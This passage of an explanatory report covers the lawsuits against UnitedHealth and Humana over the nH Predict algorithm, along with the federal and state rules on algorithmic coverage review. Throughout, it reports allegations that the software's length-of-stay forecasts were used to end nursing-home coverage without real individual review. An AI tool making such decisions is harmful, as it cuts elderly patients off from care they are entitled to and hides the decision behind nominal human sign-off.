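Most of the case failed because of preemption, the rule that federal law displaces state law on the same matter. All seven of the plaintiffs' claims rest on state law. Since 2003, federal standards for Medicare Advantage have superseded "any State law or regulation" except laws on licensing and insurers' solvency. Before then, they superseded only inconsistent state laws.

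This clause did not clearly cover common law, the judge-made rules on contracts and civil wrongs. The Supreme Court had read a similar clause in a boating safety law to exclude it. Tunheim pointed out that Congress had written "a law or regulation" in the boating statute and "any" in the Medicare one, and that only the boating statute expressly preserved common-law claims. He then applied the Eighth Circuit's test, under which a state law is overridden if it regulates the same subject as a Medicare standard or frustrates the purpose of one. Whether each claim survived depended on what a court would have to judge to resolve it.

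| Claim | What a court would have to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its own documents | Survived |
| Breach of the implied covenant of good faith | The same promise | Survived |
| Unjust enrichment | Which care UnitedHealth should have paid for | Fell |
| Insurance bad faith | Whether the denials and the use of nH Predict were reasonable | Fell |
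| Three claims under Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes | Whether UnitedHealth used reasonable standards to assess claims | Fell |

Federal rules already prescribe what a plan must cover and how an insurer must decide whether care is necessary. A jury that applied a state standard of reasonable conduct to those decisions would be regulating the same subject. Tunheim dismissed those five claims with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot file them again.

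The two surviving claims depend on a sentence in the Evidence of Coverage, the document that sets out the terms of a member's plan. UnitedHealthcare tells members there that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on their care, and does not mention artificial intelligence. Tunheim reasoned that a court only has to compare the company's conduct with its own words to decide whether it kept that promise.

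This distinction could be challenged on appeal, because federal rules also govern who may deny coverage. Tunheim cited one of those rules when he dismissed the bad-faith claim. UnitedHealth could argue that a dispute over who made the decision therefore concerns a subject that federal rules already cover. The plaintiffs can reply that they are enforcing the company's own promise rather than a state standard. That reply is convincing as long as the court keeps to the wording of the promise, but weaker if a jury has to decide how carefully a physician must read a file before the decision counts as the physician's own.

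The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, reached a different result in July 2026, holding that federal law preempted legal claims about UnitedHealthcare's marketing. That ruling does not bind Tunheim, and it concerned marketing rather than a promise in a contract. But a brochure and an Evidence of Coverage can contain the same statement about who reviews claims, so whether a member can sue could depend on which document the member read.

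UnitedHealth's lawyer, Pappas (2025), asked for permission to seek reconsideration or clarification of the ruling. Tunheim refused to reconsider but clarified in June 2025 that the contract claims "are limited to breaches of EOC [Evidence of Coverage] terms".

Under that limit, Lokken's estate could prove that he needed more therapy and still lose if a physician made the mistake. It could also show a breach without proving that he needed another day of care. The promise's wording helps UnitedHealth because "clinical services staff" can include nurses and therapists, and it doesn't forbid them to consult software. Ending payment automatically based on a forecast would clearly break the promise, but the process the company describes, in which a coordinator uses the forecast to pick a review date and a physician then decides without relying on it, would not.

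A case is harder to judge when a physician approves the forecast date without really reading the file. The 2021 internal complaints about physicians who cut patients off are relevant to whether this happened. The implied covenant may help the plaintiffs in such a case, because it generally bars a party from following the letter of a contract while depriving the other side of what it bargained for.

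### The fight over evidence

In August 2025 UnitedHealth asked the court to split discovery, the process in which each side must hand over evidence. The first phase would have covered only whether nH Predict replaced physicians in decisions about the named plaintiffs' nursing care. The company would then have sought judgment before producing any evidence about other members.

If physicians really decided all these cases, the proposal might have ended the suit without a search through years of company records. But a handful of patient files cannot show whether payment tended to stop on the forecast date across thousands of stays. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, rejected the proposal in September. She found that splitting discovery into stages would cause delay, duplicate work and arguments over which requests belonged to which stage, according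 to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

The two sides were back before the same judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota within months. On March 9, 2026, she granted much of what the plaintiffs wanted.

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing reviews | Policies and training materials from 2017 on, and documents that discuss nH Predict | Policies for inpatient rehabilitation and long-term acute care |
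| Design of nH Predict | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, whether the company meant it to supplant physicians' decisions, and who developed it | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
| Purchase of naviHealth | Documents on plans for post-acute care claims and projected savings | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
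| Oversight | The AI Review Board's work on nH Predict and its members' names | Internal investigations of other algorithms |

UnitedHealth had objected to producing anything from before July 2019, when it says it first used the tool. Elkins included the earlier years so that the plaintiffs could compare the company's practices before and after that date. She also ordered the company to provide the names, phone numbers and last known addresses of the medical directors and coordinators involved in notices of non-coverage for 300 members of the proposed class. The plaintiffs can use this list to find former employees who did not talk to STAT.

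The exclusions limit what the plaintiffs can prove, because without the data and code their experts cannot rebuild the tool or test its accuracy. The design documents and staff records are more useful for the contract claims, since a breach depends on how employees used the forecast, not on how accurate it was. Elkins excluded rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care because UnitedHealth had supplied a sworn statement that naviHealth does not use nH Predict in those settings, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence against it.

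UnitedHealth could not meet the original March 30 deadline because of the volume of data and because some records went back nearly nine years. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that Judge Elkins extended the deadline to April 29. She granted another short extension on May 4 in the *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026).

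### What a broken promise is worth

The plaintiffs' main theory of damages is that members paid a "price premium". They argue that members paid for insurance in which clinicians decide claims but received insurance in which software decided them, and so overpaid. Alternatively, they seek compensation for the harm the breaches caused.

Compensation based on a price premium can be far smaller than compensation for lost care. If a member paid $50 a month and an expert calculated that the plan was worth 5 percent less without the promised review, the overpayment would be $30 a year. Lokken's family says it spent about $150,000. But a price premium is much easier to calculate for a whole class, since one formula covers every member, including those who never needed a nursing home. Compensation for lost care would require evidence about each patient. The court might also have to consider whether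 a physician who ignored the forecast would have approved more days, which comes close to the Medicare coverage questions that Tunheim removed from the case.

Some members may have paid no premium. The plaintiffs allege that Kell paid $130 a month, but UnitedHealth says her plan had no premium. If the company is right, the plaintiffs need another way to show that she overpaid.

UnitedHealth's main response to the theory is the filed-rate doctrine, which bars courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with or approved by a regulator. Medicare Advantage insurers submit bids to CMS, and the plaintiffs' lawyers acknowledge that the bids contain the calculations behind each premium. If a jury decided that a plan was worth $47.50 instead of $50, UnitedHealth could argue that the jury had replaced the approved price with its own.

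Riebel and colleagues reply that they do not dispute the premium and want damages because the company did not deliver the service the premium covered. Courts have allowed some such claims. In 2023 Tunheim himself declined to apply the doctrine in a case against another insurer, where the regulator had not been told of the disputed practice. What UnitedHealth told CMS about naviHealth and nH Predict could therefore matter. If CMS approved the bids without knowing how the company used the tool, the plaintiffs could argue that the agency never approved a price for that kind of review.

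They also objected that UnitedHealth had raised the defense too late. The company told them in May 2026 that it planned to use the defense but did not ask the court for permission until August 10. Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to argue it anyway on September 1, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). Her ruling does not decide whether the defense is right.

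### The timetable

In May 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set these dates:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Plaintiffs' motion to certify a class | December 31, 2026 |
| End of fact discovery | March 11, 2027 |
| Motions to decide the case without a trial | July 29, 2027 |
| Ready for trial | About December 6, 2027 |

Those dates have probably changed. When Elkins allowed the filed-rate defense, she postponed the plaintiffs' expert disclosures by a month, to October 14, and told both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines. Georgetown Law's litigation tracker lists a new scheduling order from September 18.

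Tunheim has not certified a class, and no court has ruled on whether nH Predict determined the outcome of anyone's claim. To win certification, the plaintiffs will need to show that the case depends on questions with the same answer for every member. The written promise helps them if its wording was the same across plans. UnitedHealth argues that the facts differ too much from one patient to the next. Evidence of a company-wide rule, such as a length-of-stay target that managers enforced, would help the plaintiffs more than individual stories of early discharge.

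### *Barrows v. Humana*

Members of Humana's plans brought a similar suit in the Western District of Kentucky in December 2023. They allege that Humana, a long-standing naviHealth client, used nH Predict to override doctors' judgments about how much care patients needed. JoAnne Barrows, a plaintiff, was 86 and had orders to keep weight off a broken leg for six weeks. She alleges that Humana ended her coverage after two weeks. An undated entry in Georgetown Law's tracker lists the case as still in briefing.

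The exhaustion and preemption rules also apply to Humana's members, but Tunheim's rulings do not bind a court in Kentucky, which is in a different federal circuit. His reasoning on contracts would help the Humana plaintiffs only if their plan documents also promise that clinicians make the decisions. If they do, the flat trend in Humana's denials of skilled nursing admissions would not defeat the claim, because an insurer can break that promise without denying more care.

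## What the rules require of an insurer that uses such a tool

The lawsuits depend on what insurers promised their members, but CMS's rules bind an insurer whatever its plan documents promise. Since 2024, CMS has explicitly applied those rules to predicted lengths of stay, too late for most of the patients in the Minnesota case. CMS issued its main rule, *Medicare Program; Contract Year 2024 Policy and Technical Changes* (2023), in April 2023 and applied it to coverage from January 1, 2024. Carol Clemens got her notice four days before that date, according to *AI-Generated Denials*.

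Before the rule, CMS had long told insurers to use criteria no more restrictive than traditional Medicare's and to consider each patient's history, physician recommendations and clinical notes. The rule turned this guidance into regulation and added detail. Because the guidance already existed in 2022, an insurer could not easily defend a denial from that year by arguing that it had been free to apply an average.

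### The 2023 rule

An insurer must cover what traditional Medicare would cover. If a hospital physician orders care in a skilled nursing facility and the patient meets Medicare's test for it, the insurer cannot refuse and send the patient home with visiting nurses to save money. It may offer home care as an alternative, but the patient can turn it down.

An insurer may add its own criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, for example where a general provision needs interpretation so that reviewers can apply it consistently. It must publish those criteria along with the evidence and reasoning behind them. The evidence must come from widely used treatment guidelines or high-quality clinical literature, and CMS ruled out evidence "derived solely from internal analyses". An insurer interpreting a general provision must also show that the clinical benefits of its criteria are highly likely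 to outweigh the harm from delayed or reduced care.

A fixed limit of 17 days for patients with a broken shoulder would fail these conditions. Medicare's test for skilled nursing is based on the care the patient needs, not the length of the stay, and naviHealth's database of past patients is not public and is not clinical literature. The 26 percent threshold for tube feeding in naviHealth's training document is different because it comes from Medicare's regulations.

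Before an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other health professional with expertise appropriate to the service must review the case. The rule sets no minimum time for the review. Each insurer must also have a committee, led by a medical director, that checks its review policies every year.

Insurers objected that the rule would make it harder to steer patients to equally good, cheaper care. One commenter warned that traditional Medicare's payment rules encourage nursing facilities to prolong stays regardless of need. That is a real problem, but insurers can still address it by reviewing ongoing stays and stopping payment once a patient no longer meets Medicare's test.

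### What CMS lets an algorithm do

Insurers asked CMS whether the new rule banned algorithms. CMS answered in a February 6, 2024 memo, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements*, that a tool may assist with coverage decisions but the insurer is responsible for making sure the tool complies. An algorithm that decides coverage from a larger data set instead of the patient's own history, the physician's recommendations or notes does not comply.

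In an example involving a tool like nH Predict, CMS said that software may forecast when a patient will be ready to leave, but "that prediction alone cannot be used as the basis" for ending payment. This is because the coverage test allows payment to end only if the patient no longer needs that level of care at that point. An insurer can determine this only by reassessing the patient before it issues the notice of non-coverage.

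The memo also bars insurers from using software to apply unpublished criteria or to change published ones over time. CMS advised insurers to check a tool for bias before using it. A memo does not have the legal force of a regulation, so an insurer could dispute CMS's reading in court. The insurer would still have to explain how a forecast satisfies a regulation that requires a decision about the individual patient.

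### A patient with a 17-day forecast

Suppose nH Predict forecasts a 17-day stay for a woman with a broken hip. On day 17 she still needs skilled therapy every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only in the facility. She meets Medicare's coverage criteria, so the insurer has to keep paying.

| Use of the forecast | Allowed? | What an auditor should check |
|---|---|---|
| Telling her family to prepare for discharge around day 17 | Yes | Whether staff presented the date as an estimate |
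| Scheduling a review for day 15 | Yes, if staff then reassess her | Whether the reviewer had current nursing and therapy notes |
| Showing the forecast to the physician who decides | CMS does not forbid it | Whether the stated reasons hold up without the forecast |
| Ending payment because similar patients have usually left by day 17 | No | Whether the reasons concern her condition or other patients' |
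| Issuing a notice because the forecast period is ending | No | Whether anyone reassessed her before the notice |

To stop paying on day 17, the insurer has to give notice by about day 15, so the physician must judge two days ahead whether the patient will still need the care. If the patient develops an infection on day 16, a decision that was reasonable when made may be wrong by day 17.

The word "alone" leaves some room for the forecast to influence a denial. If her notes are ambiguous about whether she needs therapy daily or only three times a week, a physician who knows that her 17 days are almost up may resolve the doubt against her, perhaps without noticing. The forecast would then decide the outcome without being the only basis for the denial. In its 2023 rule, CMS told insurers to judge what is reasonable and necessary for a patient in the way "that most favorably provides access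 to services", which weighs against denying care in such a case.

An auditor who reads only this woman's file can establish that the denial was wrong but may not be able to tell why. The best clue would be the previous review. Suppose the coordinator approved more days on day 10, and the file shows no change by day 15 except that the forecast date is closer. The forecast is then a likely reason for the denial, though a stricter reviewer could also explain it. The auditor would need the records of many patients to tell which.

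### Audits and penalties

CMS can request such records. Under the 2023 rule, it may examine every aspect of an insurer's decision-making, including tools owned by outside companies. The insurer must still meet its duties even if a vendor claims that its software is proprietary.

For 2024, CMS planned audits of insurers that together covered about 88 percent of Medicare Advantage members. Physicians working for CMS would re-examine denied requests. Auditors would also check whether insurers had published their internal criteria, used reviewers with the right expertise and set up the required committees. These checks can catch a wrongful denial or an unqualified reviewer. But in its plan CMS did not mention comparing forecasts with the dates insurers stopped paying, the check most likely to expose misuse of nH Predict.

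CMS can respond to violations with warning letters, corrective action plans, fines, or a ban on enrolling new members. No CMS penalty against a Medicare Advantage insurer over an algorithm is publicly known. The lack of known penalties is only weak evidence that insurers comply, because auditors judge the coverage decision rather than the software. If an insurer cut off patients' coverage on the dates an algorithm forecast, CMS might penalize it for failing to apply Medicare's criteria and never mention the forecasts in the public notice.

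Problems appear to have continued after the rule took effect. The federal inspectors found that in June 2024 insurers were still reversing nearly all the skilled nursing denials that were appealed. Commenters in CMS's *Response to comments (60-day)* complained that insurers made their internal criteria hard to find and did not follow the rules for coverage decisions and appeals. CMS replied that requests for stronger publication rules were outside the scope of the data collection open for comment.

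Health systems can also put pressure on an insurer by refusing to accept its plans. HealthPartners, a Minnesota health care organization, announced that it would stop accepting UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans in 2025, citing a denial rate ten times that of other insurers. Raza, Gerke and colleagues (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, report that the two sides eventually reached a deal. Such a threat may get an insurer's attention faster than an audit, but patients risk losing their doctors while it lasts.

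### Changes since 2024

In November 2024, under President Biden, CMS (2024) proposed "guardrails" for artificial intelligence and clearer limits on insurers' internal criteria. The AI provision would have required insurers to deliver services equitably whether people or automated systems were involved, according to Manatt's *CMS Proposed Rule for Medicare Advantage Plans Details Equity Requirements*. Sidley's *CMS Proposes Artificial Intelligence Limits and Utilization Management Guardrails for Medicare Advantage* says the provision was meant to prevent bias and unequal treatment.

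The Trump administration dropped the AI provision in April 2025, as CMS's *Contract Year 2026 Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage Program* (2025) records. That did not repeal the 2023 rule or withdraw the 2024 memo. The provision might have made little difference to a patient facing an early cut-off, because a tool can be equally wrong for every group. The proposed limits on internal criteria were more relevant to the dispute over nH Predict, but the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) reports that CMS put those off until later rulemaking.

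The same 2025 rule clarified that patients can appeal decisions an insurer makes during care, as well as those it makes before or after. Patients in skilled nursing facilities gained less from this than others because they already had the fast appeal. CMS also required insurers to notify a provider of the decision when the provider made the request on the patient's behalf. In a nursing facility, this could alert staff who can help with an appeal.

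In April 2026 CMS removed a safeguard that might have revealed unequal effects of review tools. Under its *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026), the committees that check insurers' review policies no longer have to include a health equity expert or publish a yearly equity analysis. CMS described these duties as burdensome. Its summary of the rule lists no new requirement for algorithms. A separate CMS proposal that month dealt with data standards and prior authorization for drugs.

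On November 20, 2026, CMS proposed another large set of changes for 2028 plans. The changes would cut payments tied to insurers' quality ratings by more than $100 billion over a decade, and lawsuits are almost certain, according to *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026). The proposal does not bind insurers unless CMS adopts it in a final rule.

### State laws and the patients they miss

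Since January 1, 2025, California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has applied to state-regulated health plans and insurers that use software, directly or through a contractor, to review medical necessity. The software must account for the patient's own clinical circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. It may not deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation.

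The act also requires insurers to review their tools' performance periodically and to let the state inspect the tools. California's Department of Managed Health Care enforces the act for health plans, and the Department of Insurance enforces it for insurers. Both can impose penalties, and a willful violation by a health plan is a crime.

Texas, Maryland, Nebraska and Arizona passed related laws in 2025. They differ mainly in how much influence they let software have on a denial.

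| Law | In force since | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | A qualified professional decides, and software may not rely solely on group data |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | Automated systems may not make a denial "wholly or partly" |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Limits similar to California's, plus reports to the state on the use of AI in denials |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | An algorithm may not be the sole basis for a denial, and insurers must disclose its use |
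| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director reviews each denial and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation |

If these laws covered the woman with the 17-day forecast, Nebraska's might allow a physician to deny her care partly because of the forecast, since the algorithm would not be the sole basis. Texas's wording is stricter, although an insurer could argue that the forecast only informed the physician's decision. Arizona's law applies whether the recommendation came from software or a nurse, so it is better suited to cases where a physician approves recommendations without reviewing them. Maryland's reports could give regulators figures that CMS does not routinely collect.

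These state laws do not protect patients in Medicare Advantage plans. Federal law preempts state rules for those plans unless they concern licensing or insurers' solvency, and rules on who may deny care and with what tools concern neither. For example, a 50-year-old Californian with state-regulated insurance can rely on SB 1120, but her 80-year-old mother in a UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plan cannot. The mother has the federal rule and memo instead, which require much the same things but leave enforcement to CMS. State insurance laws generally do not apply to employers' self-funded health plans either.

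Federal efforts to curb state AI laws could weaken protection for people with insurance other than Medicare Advantage. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and told agencies to consider withholding some funding from states that have them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. State insurance laws also have some protection under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which generally keeps federal statutes from overriding them unless those federal statutes specifically concern insurance. The outcome changes little for Medicare Advantage members because state laws on coverage reviews do not apply to them.

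### Whether a human reviewer is enough

Almost all these rules rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Critics doubt that this works when the person has little time and the software has already suggested an answer. *AI-Generated Denials* describes a California lawsuit that accuses Cigna of denying claims automatically, without the individual physician review it owed its members. The case concerns employer-sponsored plans and its claims remain allegations, but it illustrates how a required physician review could become a formality. naviHealth's internal messages from 2021 suggest the same problem.

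Jennifer Oliva, a law professor cited in *AI-Generated Denials*, wrote that CMS left "numerous unanswered questions" about how insurers may use these algorithms. The Senate investigators also wanted more specific guidance on separating forecasts from coverage decisions. In June 2024, four months after CMS's memo, more than 50 members of Congress told the agency in a letter that insurers were still using AI tools to deny care wrongly, and asked for more oversight. *AI-Generated Denials* recommends that insurers share more information about denials and that CMS make appeals easier to use.

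Critics also argue that regulators cannot see how the tools work. In Medicare Advantage, however, CMS has the legal authority to demand access to them. Patients and researchers have no such right. They can read an insurer's published criteria, but those would not show whether a forecast had influenced a physician.

Insurers and their supporters reply that software speeds up reviews, so patients get care sooner. Raza and colleagues accept this as a potential benefit and add that some denials are justified because they prevent spending on low-value care. Commenters on the 2023 rule argued that commercial review tools combine Medicare's rules with medical evidence, which helps reviewers make consistent, evidence-based decisions. Insurers can also point to existing oversight, including CMS audits and an appeal in which the insurer must prove that ending coverage is right.

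Speed is a strong argument for using a tool to approve care, because patients with clear cases are approved in minutes and a mistaken approval costs the insurer money rather than harming the patient's health. This argument does not justify faster denials. Consistency is valuable when a tool applies Medicare's criteria to each patient's records, but much less so when it applies an average to patients who differ. Appeals help only the minority of patients who file them.

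An insurer could make the reviewing physician's signature stronger evidence of an independent decision. It could withhold the forecast until the physician had recorded a decision and the clinical reasons for it. It could also log which documents the physician opened, and have a second physician, who had seen neither the forecast nor the decision, review a random sample of cases. CMS does not require any of these steps. They would cost little compared with a nursing stay, and an insurer whose physicians do decide without the forecast could use the results to prove it.
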